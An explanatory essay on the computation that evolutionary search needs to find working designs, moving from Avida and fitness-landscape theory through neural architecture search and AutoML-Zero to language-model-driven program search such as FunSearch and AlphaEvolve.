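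The best mixture reduced the work about 300-fold compared with equally likely bytes. To choose it, the researchers had to know which symbols were instructions and why 64 was useful, but they didn't have to design a self-copying program.

In these experiments, unlike in the search for EQU, it is feasible to find a working program by drawing at random. One in 29 million random programs is a copier, so copiers are about as common as programs that begin with a particular three-byte string. *Self-replication and Computational Universality* (2025) describes earlier work in which John Koza also found self-copying programs, written in Lisp, by random search.

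Copiers are rarer in some languages. In SUBLEQ, which has only one instruction, the shortest copier Agüera y Arcas and colleagues could write was 60 bytes long, or 25 bytes in a modified version. Copiers spread quickly when the researchers added one, but none arose from random code even after billions of executions. If the 25-byte copier were the only one, a random string of that length would match it about once in 10^60 attempts.

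### Search time with and without intermediate rewards

These experiments had different results because of how search time grows with the number of parts. The 20-letter string in the first section showed how much time a search can save by keeping partial successes.

For a target of L symbols from an alphabet of b, Arthur (2026), in *Adaptation by Cumulative Selection*, gives these average numbers of attempts:

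- Drawing the whole target at random takes b^L.
- Keeping correct symbols, but finding them in a fixed order, takes about bL.
- Keeping correct symbols in any order, and redrawing all the wrong ones at each attempt, takes about b(ln L + 0.58).

Doubling L squares the number of attempts for random drawing, doubles it for the fixed order and barely changes it for the last method.

Real searches often fall between these cases, with a reward only after several parts are in place. Suppose a search has to complete a string in blocks of k symbols, in order, and gets a reward only when a whole block is correct. If it redraws the current block at random each time, it needs about (L/k) × b^k attempts, where L is the length of the string and b is the number of possible symbols. The table applies this formula to a string of 20 DNA letters.

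| Letters that must be right together | Average attempts |
|---|---|
| 1 | 80 |
| 2 | 160 |
| 5 | 4,096 |
| 10 | 2.1 million |
| 20 | 1.1 trillion |

The size of the largest unrewarded jump therefore matters much more than the total length. In Avida, rewards for simpler functions made the final jump small. The first program to perform EQU differed from its parent by one mutation in 19 of the 23 successful populations and by two in the other four.

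*The Time Scale of Evolutionary Innovation* (Chatterjee, Pavlogiannis and colleagues, 2014) studies how long a population takes to find a genetic sequence with a new function. It assumes that selection favours nothing until the population reaches a target region, which includes every sequence close enough to some ideal one. If the region is too narrow, the average search time grows exponentially with the length of the sequence, even if the search starts only a few mutations away. This is because most mutations change letters that were already right, and once a sequence has drifted away, far more of the possible changes keep it outside the target than bring it back.

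They show that running many independent searches does not solve the problem when the searches start far from the target. Recombination, the mixing of genes from two parents, does not solve it either, because it speeds up the search by at most a factor proportional to the sequence's length.

One proposal is that evolution avoids exponential search times by repeatedly starting near a solution. For example, a cell may accidentally duplicate a gene that already does something similar. The original keeps doing its job while the copy mutates, and if the copy goes wrong, later duplications provide new copies. The number of searches then grows only as a fixed power of the gene's length, as long as the number of mutations needed stays the same.

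Suppose a gene of 1,000 letters, about the average for bacteria, needs two particular changes. It has 3,000 possible single-letter mutations, so the first two mutations in a fresh copy will be the right pair about once in 4.5 million attempts. Three particular changes would take about 4.5 billion attempts. Finding one exact sequence of that length from scratch would take about 10^602 attempts.

This gives an engineer a reason to save parts that work and make many modified copies of them, which can be done without knowing why they work. But Chatterjee and colleagues assume that a good starting sequence already exists, so we can't tell from their result how much computation it took to find the first one.

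In 2009 the computer scientist Leslie Valiant proposed a more general test of what evolution can achieve. He called a class of functions evolvable if a population could reach any function in it using only information about how well each variant performs, with the population size and the number of generations growing no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. Some classes of simple functions are evolvable, but parity functions are not.

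Suppose a light depends on a hidden subset of 100 switches and is on whenever an odd number of the switches in that subset are on. For random switch settings, a rule that uses all but one of the right switches predicts the light correctly only half the time, no better than guessing. Selection for accuracy therefore can't favor a partly correct rule, and a blind search has about 10^30 subsets to try. But someone who knows the odd-number rule, though not the subset, can treat each observation as an equation and use ordinary algebra to find the subset from a little over 100 observations, in about a million steps.

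### Uphill paths that take too long

Even a search that earns a reward at every step may be slow. Biologists describe the possible genomes as a fitness landscape, in which each genome's height is its fitness and its neighbours are the genomes one mutation away. Kaznatcheev (2013), in *Complexity of evolutionary equilibria in static fitness landscapes*, studies a standard model in which the effect of each gene depends on K other genes. He proves that when K is 2 or more, some landscapes have starting points from which every uphill path to a peak is exponentially long.

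Some fitness landscapes have a short path to the peak that selection does not follow. *Simulating Evolution on Fitness Landscapes represented by Valued Constraint Satisfaction Problems* (2019) describes an example from Kaznatcheev's later work. The landscape has a single peak, each genome has 2n genes with two versions each, and the population always moves to the fittest genome one mutation away. The population takes 2^(n+1) − 2 steps to reach the peak. With 100 genes, that is about 2 × 10^15 steps, even though the peak is only two uphill mutations from the starting point. A direct uphill path always exists in landscapes of this type, but taking the largest immediate improvement leads the population away from it.

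How quickly a search reaches a peak therefore depends on how it chooses among improvements. *When is local search both effective and efficient?* (Vazquez Alferez, 2024) analyses a class of single-peaked landscapes in which the genes can be ordered so that the best version of each depends only on those before it. Choosing improvements at random reaches the peak quickly on all of these landscapes, while always choosing the largest improvement can take exponentially many steps.

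The University of Oxford's *New research using theoretical computer science to understand evolution* compares a hard landscape to a maze and reports Kaznatcheev's argument that such landscapes make open-ended evolution possible, because a population that never reaches a peak can keep improving. But the hard landscapes are worst cases, like those in van Rooij and colleagues' proof, and nobody has shown that the landscape for intelligence is one of them. A population also doesn't need to reach a peak to become intelligent. Kaznatcheev's results give us reason not to assume that a steady series of rewards guarantees a fast search, but we cannot use them to estimate how much computation it took to evolve human intelligence.

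### How much information selection can add

The rate at which selection can add information to a genome is also limited. Each DNA letter can store 2 bits, so selection adds 2n bits if it fixes a particular letter at each of n positions that would otherwise be random. It can do this only through differences in how many offspring individuals leave, and those differences are limited.

In a 2003 textbook, the physicist David MacKay estimated how many bits of information a population gains per generation. He used a simple model in which each of G bits in a genome contributes independently to fitness and the fittest half of the population survives. The population gains about one bit per generation without sex but can gain on the order of √G bits with it, because recombination can bring together good variants that arose in different individuals. At the human genome's maximum capacity of 6 × 10^9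 bits, √G is about 77,000.

Hledík, Barton and Tkačik (2022), in *Accumulation and maintenance of information in evolution*, prove a more general limit:

information gained per generation ≤ k × N × C.

N is the population size, and k is 1 for asexual reproduction or 2 if selection acts on both parents. C measures how much fitness varies within the population. If half the individuals leave twice the average number of offspring and the rest leave none, C is 1 bit. With little variation in fitness, C is close to zero.

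Earlier researchers had concluded that the limit was about C, without the factor of N. Hledík and colleagues explain that this is correct when selection is so strong that it spreads a gene through the population in one generation. Most of the effect of selection then goes into making the gene spread quickly, which adds no information to the final genome. Weak selection can add as much as N times the information for the same total variation in fitness, especially when it acts on many genes at once.

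They give an example with an effective population of 10,000, sexual reproduction and a C of 0.03. The limit is then 600 bits per generation, or 6 × 10^8 bits in a million generations, which is a tenth of the human genome's capacity. They think real evolution was probably slower, because selection is sometimes strong and can change direction. At 600 bits per generation, 300,000 generations of hominins could have added at most 1.8 × 10^8 bits, or 3% of the genome's capacity.

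If we count every birth as a test, the limit in the example also means that a search can gain at most 0.06 bits per birth. Filling the genome with 6 × 10^9 bits would therefore take at least 10^11 births. If each individual had a human brain that ran for thirty years, using 10^24 FLOP, the total would be 10^35 FLOP. This is a million times less than Cotra's anchor, so the limit on information does not explain why the anchor is so large. But 10^35 FLOP is only a minimum, and a search that reaches it may not exist.

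### Computation per bit

Dividing Cotra's 10^41 FLOP by the 6 × 10^9 bits in a human genome gives about 1.7 × 10^31 FLOP per bit. That is as much computation as 17 million human brains perform in thirty years. There are several reasons not to treat this as the computation needed to produce one bit of design.

The 10^41 FLOP cover all nervous systems, most of them in worms outside our ancestry, while the 6 × 10^9 bits are the capacity of the human genome alone. The same history also produced the genomes of every other animal. Much of the human genome is probably close to random, so selection likely put far less information there than it can hold. If selection supplied a tenth of the maximum, the FLOP per bit would be ten times higher. Some of that information also dates from before the first neurons, a period for which the anchor includes no computation.

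Bits also differ in difficulty. A bit that immediately helps an animal can spread after a few trials, while a bit that helps only in combination with 20 others may take an astronomical number. We therefore can't use the average to predict what the next improvement would require. The average is useful mainly for comparing evolution with the minimum from Hledík and colleagues' example, which is about 1.7 × 10^25 FLOP per bit if every test takes a human brain thirty years. Evolution used a million times more per bit than that minimum, which leaves room for a more efficient blind search but doesn't show how to build one.

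### From a few dozen instructions to a brain

Intermediate rewards should have the same effect in much larger systems, because the effect follows from the arithmetic of search rather than from anything specific to Avida. A programmer who wants to evolve intelligence will need candidates that can improve through small, useful changes. If an essential ability requires many changes before any of them helps, a larger computer will be of little use, because each additional simultaneous change multiplies the work.

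The figure of 27 million genomes can't be applied to human intelligence. EQU is a single function that uses a few dozen instructions, and the experiment doesn't show how the number of genomes would grow for something thousands of times more complex. Each test also took very little computation. The original Avida program needed only 189 instruction steps to produce an offspring, and the computer could check an answer by comparing 32 digits. If each of 27 million candidates were a human brain that had to run for thirty years, one success would take about 3 × 10^31 FLOP.

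Larger genomes are also harder to maintain, because copying errors destroy information as selection adds it. Hledík and colleagues cite a result that, without recombination, a population can maintain only about ln(N)/μ bits, where N is the population size and μ is the mutation rate at each position. For Avida's 3,600 programs and mutation rate of 0.0025 per instruction, the limit is roughly 3,300 bits, or about 700 instructions. A programmer could evolve larger genomes by lowering the mutation rate or adding recombination, but not just by running the same system for longer.

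Evolution did not have to put everything a brain can do into the genome. *How Intractability Spans the Cognitive and Evolutionary Levels of Explanation* examines theories that minds handle hard problems using shortcuts supplied by evolution. For three such approaches, no feasible method can find the right shortcuts in every case, so evolution faces a hard problem in place of the mind. Evolution has much less to do if it selects for general problem-solving ability, because each individual then does the hard work during its life. These are worst-case results, but they suggest that evolving a system that can learn could take far less search than evolving each of its skills separately.

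Evolving a general learner still requires a path of useful steps. Animals from worms to apes survive with nervous systems of very different complexity, so many intermediate stages were viable. But we can't tell from living animals and fossils how many mutations had to occur together at each stage, or how many alternative routes there were. EQU could evolve by so many routes that leaving one or two simpler functions unrewarded lowered the success rate only from 46% to 34%. If intelligence has as many routes, an engineer could succeed with fairly crude intermediate tests, but if it has only a few, leaving out one necessary reward could make the search infeasible.

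## Evolutionary search for network designs and learning rules

The programs that evolved in Avida were tiny, but researchers have also used evolutionary search to improve practical neural networks. Neural architecture search automates decisions about how many layers a network has, what each layer computes and how the layers connect. The evolutionary version makes blind changes to the design, but each candidate then learns its task by gradient training. Similarly, selection shapes an animal's genome, and the animal learns during its life.

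### Evolving image classifiers

A typical search keeps a population of designs and repeats five steps:

1. The program stores each design as a description that it can edit, such as a list of layers and connections.
2. It picks a few designs at random and makes the most accurate one the parent.
3. It copies the parent and makes a random change, for example by adding a layer.
4. It trains the new network briefly and measures its accuracy on pictures that it did not train on.
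5. It adds the new design to the population and removes another, either the worst of those it picked or the oldest.

Real, Moore and colleagues (2017), in *Large-Scale Evolution of Image Classifiers*, ran a search of this kind on CIFAR-10, a collection of small images in ten classes. Their program repeatedly picked two networks at random from a population of 1,000, deleted the worse one and mutated a copy of the better one. The initial networks had a single layer and no convolutions, so they performed very badly. The researchers allowed eleven kinds of mutation, such as inserting a convolution or changing the learning rate (how far training adjusts the network at each step), which they chose to resemble changes a human designer might try.

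Five runs reached an average accuracy of 94.1%. Each used about 9 × 10^19 FLOP, about nine times Carlsmith's figure for training ResNet-152. The best network scored 94.6%, compared with 96.7% for the best hand-designed network that Real and colleagues listed.

They also ran a control without selection, in which the program copied and deleted networks at random. It reached 87.3% in the same time on the same hardware. But it performed only 2 × 10^17 FLOP, because it mostly produced small networks that trained quickly, and the computers spent much of their time on setup. Part of the gap may therefore come from the control doing much less training.

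A new network also kept its parent's trained connection strengths, called weights, wherever the layers still matched. When the researchers turned this off, accuracy fell to 92.2%. Natural selection had no such shortcut, because genes don't carry what an animal's brain has learned.

In *Regularized Evolution for Image Classifier Architecture Search*, Real, Aggarwal and colleagues (2018) gave the search much less to decide. They fixed the overall structure of the network and let the program design only two small modules, which the network repeats many times. Each module combines two inputs five times, and the program chooses one of eight standard operations for each input. That still allows about 3 × 10^29 descriptions of the pair of modules, counting duplicates. The program tested 20,000 of them on 450 graphics chips in about a week. At peak speed, the chips would have done about 10^21 FLOP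 in that time, so the true figure is probably lower.

In this search, the program always removed the oldest design instead of the worst. Training involves some randomness, so a mediocre design can get a high score by luck. If the program keeps its best scorers, a lucky design can stay for the whole search and leave many descendants. If it eventually removes every network, a design can last only if its copies also score well after fresh training. Real and colleagues offer this explanation as a conjecture, supported by a small test in which noisy scores were the only difficulty.

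They enlarged the best design by hand and trained it on ImageNet, where it scored 83.9%, compared with 81.5% for the best hand-designed network in their comparison. They describe it as the first evolved network to beat human designs on that test. Much of the margin came from size, though. When the evolved network was about the same size as two networks from other automated searches, it scored 82.8%, while those networks scored 82.7% and 82.9%.

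### The Evolved Transformer

The Transformer, published in 2017, is a network design that most language models still build on. *The Evolved Transformer* (So, Liang and Le, 2019) tried to improve it by evolution, using English-to-German translation as the test. The search space contained about 7 × 10^115 designs and was designed to include the Transformer so that it could be part of the starting population.

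Training a Transformer fully on this task took ten hours on one of Google's TPU v2 chips, which was too long to repeat for every candidate. The researchers instead trained each candidate for a short time and gave more training only to those that scored above a hurdle based on the population's average. More than 13,000 of the 15,000 candidates failed at the first hurdle. The search took 979 million training steps, compared with 3.6 billion if every candidate had received the maximum.

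At 300,000 steps per ten hours, 979 million steps take about 33,000 chip-hours. If each chip ran at its peak of roughly 4.5 × 10^13 FLOP/s, the total would be about 5 × 10^21 FLOP. The search produced a design that matched the quality of a large Transformer while using 37.6% fewer parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). Its advantage shrank as the networks grew. On BLEU, a 100-point measure of how closely a translation matches human ones, the evolved design led by 0.7 points at 7 million parameters but only 0.2 at about 210 million.

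A smaller experiment by So and colleagues is more informative about blind search. They ran the search three times starting from the Transformer and three times starting from random designs. They measured perplexity, which is lower when a network predicts the right words with more confidence. The searches from the Transformer reached an average of 4.50, compared with 4.75 for the Transformer itself. The searches from random designs reached 5.23. With a budget of up to 446 million training steps, they found nothing as good as the human-designed Transformer.

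Emma Strubell, Ananya Ganesh and Andrew McCallum estimated in *Energy and Policy Considerations for Deep Learning in NLP* (2019) that the main search had emitted about 284 tonnes of carbon dioxide, roughly as much as five cars over their lifetimes, including fuel. David Patterson and colleagues replied in *Carbon Emissions and Large Neural Network Training* (2021), which put the figure at about 3.2 tonnes, 88 times less. Most of the difference arose because the search had used much smaller training runs than Strubell and her colleagues assumed. The rest came from Google's more efficient chips and data centres.

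Patterson's co-authors included all three designers of the search, who had an interest in a low figure but also had the records. Their correction seems right, because each candidate trained on a single chip, according to the original paper. Both sides accepted the published number of training steps and disagreed only about the energy per step. If outsiders can be wrong by a factor of 88 about a documented search that ended months earlier, it is not surprising that estimates for 600 million years of evolution differ by much more.

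### Random search in a well-designed space

None of these results shows how much the search contributed and how much came from the people who chose the set of possible designs. One way to find out is to test designs drawn at random from that set. If they do almost as well as the designs the search found, the set must be full of good ones.

Li and Talwalkar (2019), in *Random Search and Reproducibility for Neural Architecture Search*, compared random search with leading search methods on two standard tests. They drew designs at random, trained them all briefly and continued only with the promising ones. On CIFAR-10, their best network had an error of 2.85%, while the published figure for ENAS, a leading search method, was 2.89%. On a test of predicting text, random search reached a perplexity of 56.4 and ENAS 56.3. DARTS, which uses gradients to choose the design, did better than random search.

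They then let all the random candidates share one set of trained weights, so scoring each one took much less computation. This version of random search roughly matched DARTS on CIFAR-10 and set a record for automated search on the text test.

Small differences between search methods are also unreliable. Li and Talwalkar examined 12 papers from major conferences and found that they could not exactly reproduce any, because code, random seeds or records of tuning were missing. Most papers reported only the best network, apparently from a single search.

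The 2018 evolutionary search for image classifiers by Real and colleagues did beat random search in a similar kind of space. However, Li and Talwalkar object that such comparisons handicap random search by training every random candidate fully, when stopping the bad ones early can save orders of magnitude of computation. Evolution therefore seems to have a real but modest advantage in these spaces.

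Random search does well here because people had already excluded nearly all the bad designs. They supplied operations known to work on images, a sensible overall structure and gradient training for the weights, each of which took researchers years to develop. The 20,000 candidates in the 2018 search therefore don't show how many a blind search would have to try to discover a good image classifier.

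### Starting from basic mathematics

Real, Liang and colleagues (2020) tried to remove most of that human knowledge in *AutoML-Zero*, the search for new algorithms that Gent described in *Science*. The search evolves a whole learning algorithm, including the part that gradient training supplied in the earlier searches.

Each candidate is a program with three parts. One sets the starting values, one makes a prediction from an example, and one uses the right answer to update the stored numbers. The instructions come from a list of 65 operations on numbers, vectors and matrices, such as adding, multiplying and taking a sine. The researchers included only operations that students typically learn by the end of high school. They left out derivatives and all machine-learning concepts, so a program for computing gradients had to evolve.

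The researchers first measured how rare good programs are. The easiest task was linear regression, in which the right answer is a weighted sum of the inputs. They made it easier by allowing only the necessary operations and fixing each part of the program at the right length. Even so, only one random program in 10^7 did better than a standard hand-written method. For the hardest of these simple tasks, about one in 10^12 did.

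Evolutionary search was five times as efficient as random search on linear regression, and its advantage grew as good programs became rarer. The measurement slightly understates this advantage, because the researchers counted at most one success from each evolutionary run.

In the next experiment, a small neural network generated the correct answers, which made the relation between inputs and answers nonlinear. Random search found no solution. With only one such task to solve, evolution produced a program that had the network's weights written into it. When the program had to work on as many as 100 tasks with different weights, fixed weights no longer worked. Evolution, though itself a blind search, then produced a two-layer network that learned by guided search, with working code for backpropagation, the standard way of computing gradients.

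That result still relied on a lot of human help, because the researchers had again allowed only the operations that such a network needs. In the main experiments, they used a much longer list of operations and started from empty programs. The programs had to tell two classes of CIFAR-10 pictures apart, with each picture shrunk to between 8 and 256 numbers. In 13 of 20 experiments, the evolved program did better on new pairs of classes than a hand-designed two-layer network.

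On full-size pictures, the best evolved program was right 84.1% of the time, compared with 82.2% for the hand-designed network and 77.7% for a simpler linear method. It used several known techniques, such as adding noise to the input and combining the weights from successive training steps. Accuracy fell by 4.1 percentage points when the researchers removed the step that combined the weights. The program had accumulated such improvements one at a time, much as populations in Avida reached EQU through simpler functions.

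Real and colleagues report that the search went through 2,000 to 10,000 programs per second on each processor core. At that rate, 10,000 cores running for five days would cover 9 × 10^12 to 4 × 10^13 programs. This is probably an upper estimate, since the larger tasks took longer. If an ordinary core performs 10^10 to 10^11 FLOP/s, one experiment used at most about 4 × 10^19 to 4 × 10^20 FLOP.

Simple improvements to the search made a large difference. In one comparison, the researchers used 1,000 cores for five days and counted how many of 30 runs produced a program better than a plain neural network:

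| Search method | Successful runs |
|---|---|
| Basic evolution | 0% |
| Also exchanging programs between cores | 0% |
| Also skipping programs that behave like earlier ones | 13% |
| Also using a second collection of pictures | 27% |
| Also stopping poor candidates early | 53% |

The improvements in the third and fifth rows resemble the savings that Shulman and Bostrom expected from engineers who improve on natural selection. Neither improvement requires any idea of what a good learning algorithm looks like. Computation also mattered, since with every improvement in place, the success rate was 10% with 100 cores and zero with 10 cores.

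People also had to correct some of the evolved programs after the search. In these programs, the learning rate was the length of a vector, which happened to be a suitable value on the small pictures. On larger pictures the value was wrong, and accuracy could fall dramatically. The researchers read the code, found the problem and replaced the calculation with a number they could adjust. Selection had favored the calculation because it worked on the test, and correcting it required people to understand the code.

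### Learning rules found by machine

Google researchers later searched for a narrower and more useful target, an optimiser, which is the rule that turns gradients into changes to a network's weights. In *Symbolic Discovery of Optimization Algorithms*, Chen, Liang and colleagues (2023) evolved programs for this job, starting from AdamW, a widely used optimiser designed by people. They simplified the winning program by hand and called the result Lion.

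The final rule is short. For each weight, Lion mixes the current gradient with a running average of earlier ones, checks whether the result is positive or negative, and moves the weight in the opposite direction by a fixed amount. Adam optimisers, including AdamW, also keep a running average of squared gradients, which they use to choose a different step for each weight. Lion uses less memory because it doesn't keep this second average (*Gradient Descent Algorithm Survey*, 2025).

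Chen and colleagues found that Lion cut the computation needed to reach the same results by up to five times on one large collection of images and by up to 2.3 times for image generators. On language modelling, Lion was similar to Adam or better. They also found cases where the improvement was small or statistically insignificant. Google has used Lion in the system that predicts which search advertisements people will click.

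Researchers can also discover learning rules without evolutionary search. In *Discovering state-of-the-art reinforcement learning algorithms* (*Nature*, 2025), Junhyuk Oh and colleagues at Google DeepMind describe a rule found this way for reinforcement learning, which trains a system, or agent, through rewards for its actions. A neural network specifies how the agents should learn. The researchers train many agents with it, compute gradients that show how changes to the network would have affected the agents' later rewards, and adjust it accordingly. The discovered rule beat all existing ones on a standard set of Atari games. Because gradients guide this search, its success is little evidence of how well a blind search would do.

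The resulting rule is also harder to read than Lion, because it consists of a network's weights, whereas Lion fits into a few lines of code. *Navigating LLM Valley* (2026), a survey of optimisers for language models, describes readability as an advantage of searching for programs, because people can analyse the result and compare it with their own designs.

The survey also raises the main practical doubt, which is that a rule that works best on small models may not work best on large ones. Researchers have to score candidates on small models because training a large one for each candidate would take far too much computation. *Navigating LLM Valley* therefore recommends especially careful tests of discovered optimisers at different model sizes. A search for intelligence would face the same problem if it replaced a lifetime with short tests that took little computation.

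Lion replaces one component of a training system, and people still choose the network, the data and the task. Most of the large gains in AI over the same period came from training bigger networks on more data with gradient descent.

### How the cost rises as people supply less

The experiments used different tasks, so they don't give a single estimate of how much computation human knowledge saves. They show that better search methods outperform random sampling by more when people supply less of that knowledge.

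| What people supplied | Random drawing | Better search |
|---|---|---|
| Good modules and overall structure, with gradient training (Li and Talwalkar) | 97.15% accuracy | 97.11% (ENAS) |
| Individual layers, with gradient training (Real and colleagues, 2017) | 87.3% accuracy | 94.1% (evolution) |
| The right operations and program lengths for linear regression (AutoML-Zero) | One success in 10^7 programs | Five times as efficient (evolution) |
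| The right operations and program lengths for a two-layer network (AutoML-Zero) | No success | Backpropagation (evolution) |

The researchers' choice of operations contributed to the last result by shrinking the search. They fixed the prediction part at three instructions, each using one of three operations, and the learning part at nine instructions, each using one of eight. This allows about 4 × 10^9 sequences of operations. If each of the twelve instructions could use any of 58 operations, as in the main experiments, there would be about 10^21 sequences, or 400 billion times as many. Both totals would be larger if they included the choice of which stored numbers each instruction uses.

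Random sampling would need more computation almost in proportion to the increase in possible programs, unless the extra operations also created many new solutions. Evolutionary search seems to have needed a much smaller increase. The main experiments used ten times as many cores as the search that rediscovered backpropagation, and most of them still beat the hand-designed network. The comparison is rough because the tasks and the standard of success differed, but it suggests that when partial successes are rewarded, the computation needed for blind search can grow much more slowly than the number of possible programs.

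Even so, starting with so little knowledge made the search much less effective. The computation used in an AutoML-Zero experiment was within a factor of about five of that used in one of the 2017 image searches. The 2017 search, which began with convolutions and gradient training available, produced networks that sorted pictures into ten classes with 94.1% accuracy. The best AutoML-Zero program chose between only two classes and was right 84.1% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

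AutoML-Zero also relied on some human knowledge. The researchers supplied matrix multiplication, separated learning from prediction and scored each program on exactly the ability they wanted. They also left out loops, so a network with many layers could evolve only if the search discovered each layer separately. Real and colleagues acknowledge that their search space still favours some kinds of algorithm. This is a small example of Lin's objection that engineers have to supply a space that contains a solution and allows a search to reach it.

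These results support the optimists in one respect. Blind search discovered backpropagation without being given derivatives, so it may only need to find a good way of learning, after which guided search can do the rest with far less computation. But the researchers knew backpropagation was in the search space because they had designed the space around it. Nobody knows which operations a search for human-level intelligence would need, or how rare the successful programs would be.

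Sceptics can point out that the most useful results depended on human designs. The search that found Lion started from AdamW, and the translation search did worse than the Transformer when it had to start without the Transformer. However, none of these researchers had a theory of intelligence. They knew which components had worked before, and that partial knowledge reduced the computation enough to make the searches practical.

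## Evolutionary search in which a language model proposes the changes

In the searches described so far, a program changed its candidates at random, within limits that researchers had set. Researchers have since started using large language models to write the changes. Such a model learns to predict text from enormous amounts of human writing and code, so it can produce a plausible new version of a program when it receives an old one. A typical search repeats the last four of these steps:

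1. A person writes a starting program and a test that gives every candidate a score.
2. The system picks a few of the better programs found so far and puts them in a prompt, the text that the model responds to. It often adds their scores and some advice about the problem.
3. The model writes a new program or a set of edits to an old one.
4. The computer runs the new program and scores it.
5. The system stores the program if it works.

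*Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) describes this kind of loop as mimicking natural selection, with the model supplying the mutations. The loop differs from a genetic algorithm mainly in the third step. A random change often breaks a program, while a language model mostly writes valid code and often tries techniques that have helped programmers elsewhere. *PACEvolve* (2026) contrasts this flexibility with older methods, which required people to define a fixed set of possible changes.

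Much of the process is still blind, because nobody needs a theory of why one variant scores higher than another. The model may give a reason for a change, such as that a bigger network will learn more complex features, but selection depends on the score, whether or not the reason is correct. The search is guided, though, because the model's proposals reflect what it has learned from human work.

### From FunSearch to AlphaEvolve

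An early success was FunSearch, a Google DeepMind system that Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues (2023) describe in *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models*. They tested it on the cap set problem, using a grid of points with eight coordinates, each of which is 0, 1 or 2. The task is to choose as many points as possible without any three lying on a line. Lines that leave one side of the grid re-enter on the other. There are around 3^1600 possibilities, or 10^763, which is too many to check.

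The researchers wrote a program that adds points in order of priority and skips any that would complete a line. The model wrote only the function that sets the priorities, starting from one that gave every point the same priority. The best function produced a set of 512 points, more than anyone had found before.

The experiments sampled on the order of a million programs from the model, and only 4 of 140 runs reached 512 points. If each run sampled a million programs, there was one successful run for every 35 million programs.

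Romera-Paredes and colleagues argue that a language model's suggestions are more effective than random mutations, and that researchers no longer have to design suitable mutations for each problem. But they thought the model used little information about the problem, and called it a source of valid programs "with occasionally interesting ideas".

People's understanding also made the search more effective. A number called the capacity measures how fast the largest cap sets grow as the number of coordinates increases. It was known to be at least 2.2180, and FunSearch raised that lower bound to 2.2184. The researchers then read the winning program, noticed a symmetry in how it treated the coordinates, and restricted the search to symmetric solutions. This raised the bound to 2.2202, a gain more than four times as large as the first.

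FunSearch evolved single functions of up to 10 or 20 lines. Its successor, AlphaEvolve, evolves whole files with hundreds of lines. Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025) say in *AlphaEvolve* that thousands of samples are enough where FunSearch used millions. This is not a controlled comparison, because the two systems worked on different problems, and AlphaEvolve also used stronger models, gave them more information and could use much more computation on each test. Unlike FunSearch, it did better with more capable models.

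AlphaEvolve's best-known result is a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices (grids of numbers) using 48 multiplications instead of the usual 64. In 1969 Volker Strassen found a method for 2 × 2 matrices that takes seven multiplications instead of eight, and applying it twice handles the 4 × 4 case with 49. Saving one multiplication in 49 matters more for large matrices, because a program can split them into blocks and save at every level. For matrices 4,096 numbers wide, six levels of splitting would reduce the number of multiplications by about 12% compared with Strassen's method.

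The original 48-step method used complex numbers, and multiplying two of those takes several ordinary multiplications, so it offered little for ordinary matrices. *Fast matrix multiplication via recursive ⟨4x4x4:48⟩ algorithms into practice* (2026) gives a version that also works with ordinary numbers, but does not claim that it runs faster in practice.

AlphaEvolve found the method indirectly, by improving another search program. The researchers gave it a standard program that uses gradients to guide its search for multiplication methods, and the language models improved that program through 15 successive changes. For some other matrix sizes, the researchers got better results by adding their own ideas to the starting program.

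Novikov and colleagues also tried AlphaEvolve on more than 50 open mathematical problems. It matched the best known answer on about 75% of them and found a better one on about 20%.

Google has also used the system on its own computers. The blog post *AlphaEvolve* (Google DeepMind, 2025) reports that an evolved rule for assigning jobs to machines recovers an average of 0.7% of Google's worldwide computing resources. AlphaEvolve also removed unnecessary bits from a circuit in an upcoming AI chip. It made one operation in the training of Gemini models 23% faster, which helped speed up the training of the models it runs on.

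### How many samples a success takes

Lange, Imajuku and Cetin (2025), of Sakana AI, tried to reduce the number of samples further with a system called *ShinkaEvolve*. One task was to fit 26 circles into a square so that the sum of their radii was as large as possible. ShinkaEvolve beat AlphaEvolve's answer by about 0.005% after testing only 150 programs.

It saves samples in three ways. It favours programs that score well but have few descendants, so that it doesn't keep returning to the same ones. Before running new programs, it checks them for near-duplicates, much as AutoML-Zero skipped programs that behaved like earlier ones. It also chooses among several language models, giving more of the work to those whose proposals have brought the largest improvements.

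The figure of 150 leaves out some human help. Gideoni, Risi and Gal (2026) point out in *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution* that ShinkaEvolve's standard prompt for the circle problem gives the best known result and suggests strategies, such as placing circles at the corners. In their tests, the system reached its published answer in all three runs with this prompt, and in one of three with a prompt that contained little such advice.

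Gideoni and colleagues then tested how much the evolutionary part contributed. In one control, they asked a model for many independent programs and kept the best. In another, they showed the model earlier programs that had run successfully, chosen at random regardless of score. They gave these methods and ShinkaEvolve $20 for each of nine mathematical problems. The table shows four of the results, with AlphaEvolve's published answers for comparison. AlphaEvolve probably had a much larger budget.

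| Problem | AlphaEvolve | ShinkaEvolve | Independent programs | Shown random earlier programs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of the radii of 26 circles (higher is better) | 2.63586 | 2.63598 | 2.632 | 2.63590 |
| Placing points to avoid small triangles (higher is better) | 0.0365 | 0.0356 | 0.0334 | 0.0365 |
| A bound in Fourier analysis (lower is better) | 0.3521 | 0.3521 | 0.3521 | 0.3521 |
| Spheres touching a central sphere in 11 dimensions (higher is better) | 593 | 402 | 438 | 438 |

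Independent sampling matched or beat ShinkaEvolve on four of the nine problems, and the second control did so on six. With small budgets, most of the success therefore seems to come from the model's proposals and the way people set up the problem. Li and Talwalkar similarly found that random search does well among network designs when people have already excluded most of the bad ones, though here the language model does much of the excluding.

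The evidence is limited because Gideoni and colleagues could afford only one ShinkaEvolve run per problem. AlphaEvolve's large lead on the sphere problem suggests that a longer search or more expert advice can still matter. Gideoni and colleagues nevertheless expect their results to hold at larger budgets.

They found that changing the problem could help more than changing the search. For the bound in Fourier analysis, they rewrote the task so that programs could search a wider class of functions. AlphaEvolve had lowered the bound from 0.3523 to 0.3521. After the rewrite, all three methods reached 0.3482, an improvement about twenty times as large. People had to supply the new formulation, which is another example of Lin's point that engineers must provide a suitable space to search.

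These controls remove selection but keep the language model, so we can't tell from them how many times more trials a blind search would need on these problems. To measure that, researchers would need the opposite control, which replaces the model's proposals with random mutations and keeps the same test and selection.

Each trial also takes more computation than a random mutation. A language model with 100 billion parameters performs about 2 × 10^11 FLOP for each token (a word or part of a word) it writes, so a program of 1,000 tokens takes about 2 × 10^14 FLOP, not counting the computation used to train the model. If an Avida instruction takes ten operations to simulate, the same amount of computation would be enough to evolve EQU about a thousand times. A language model is therefore worth using only when it saves many trials or when each test takes a lot of computation.

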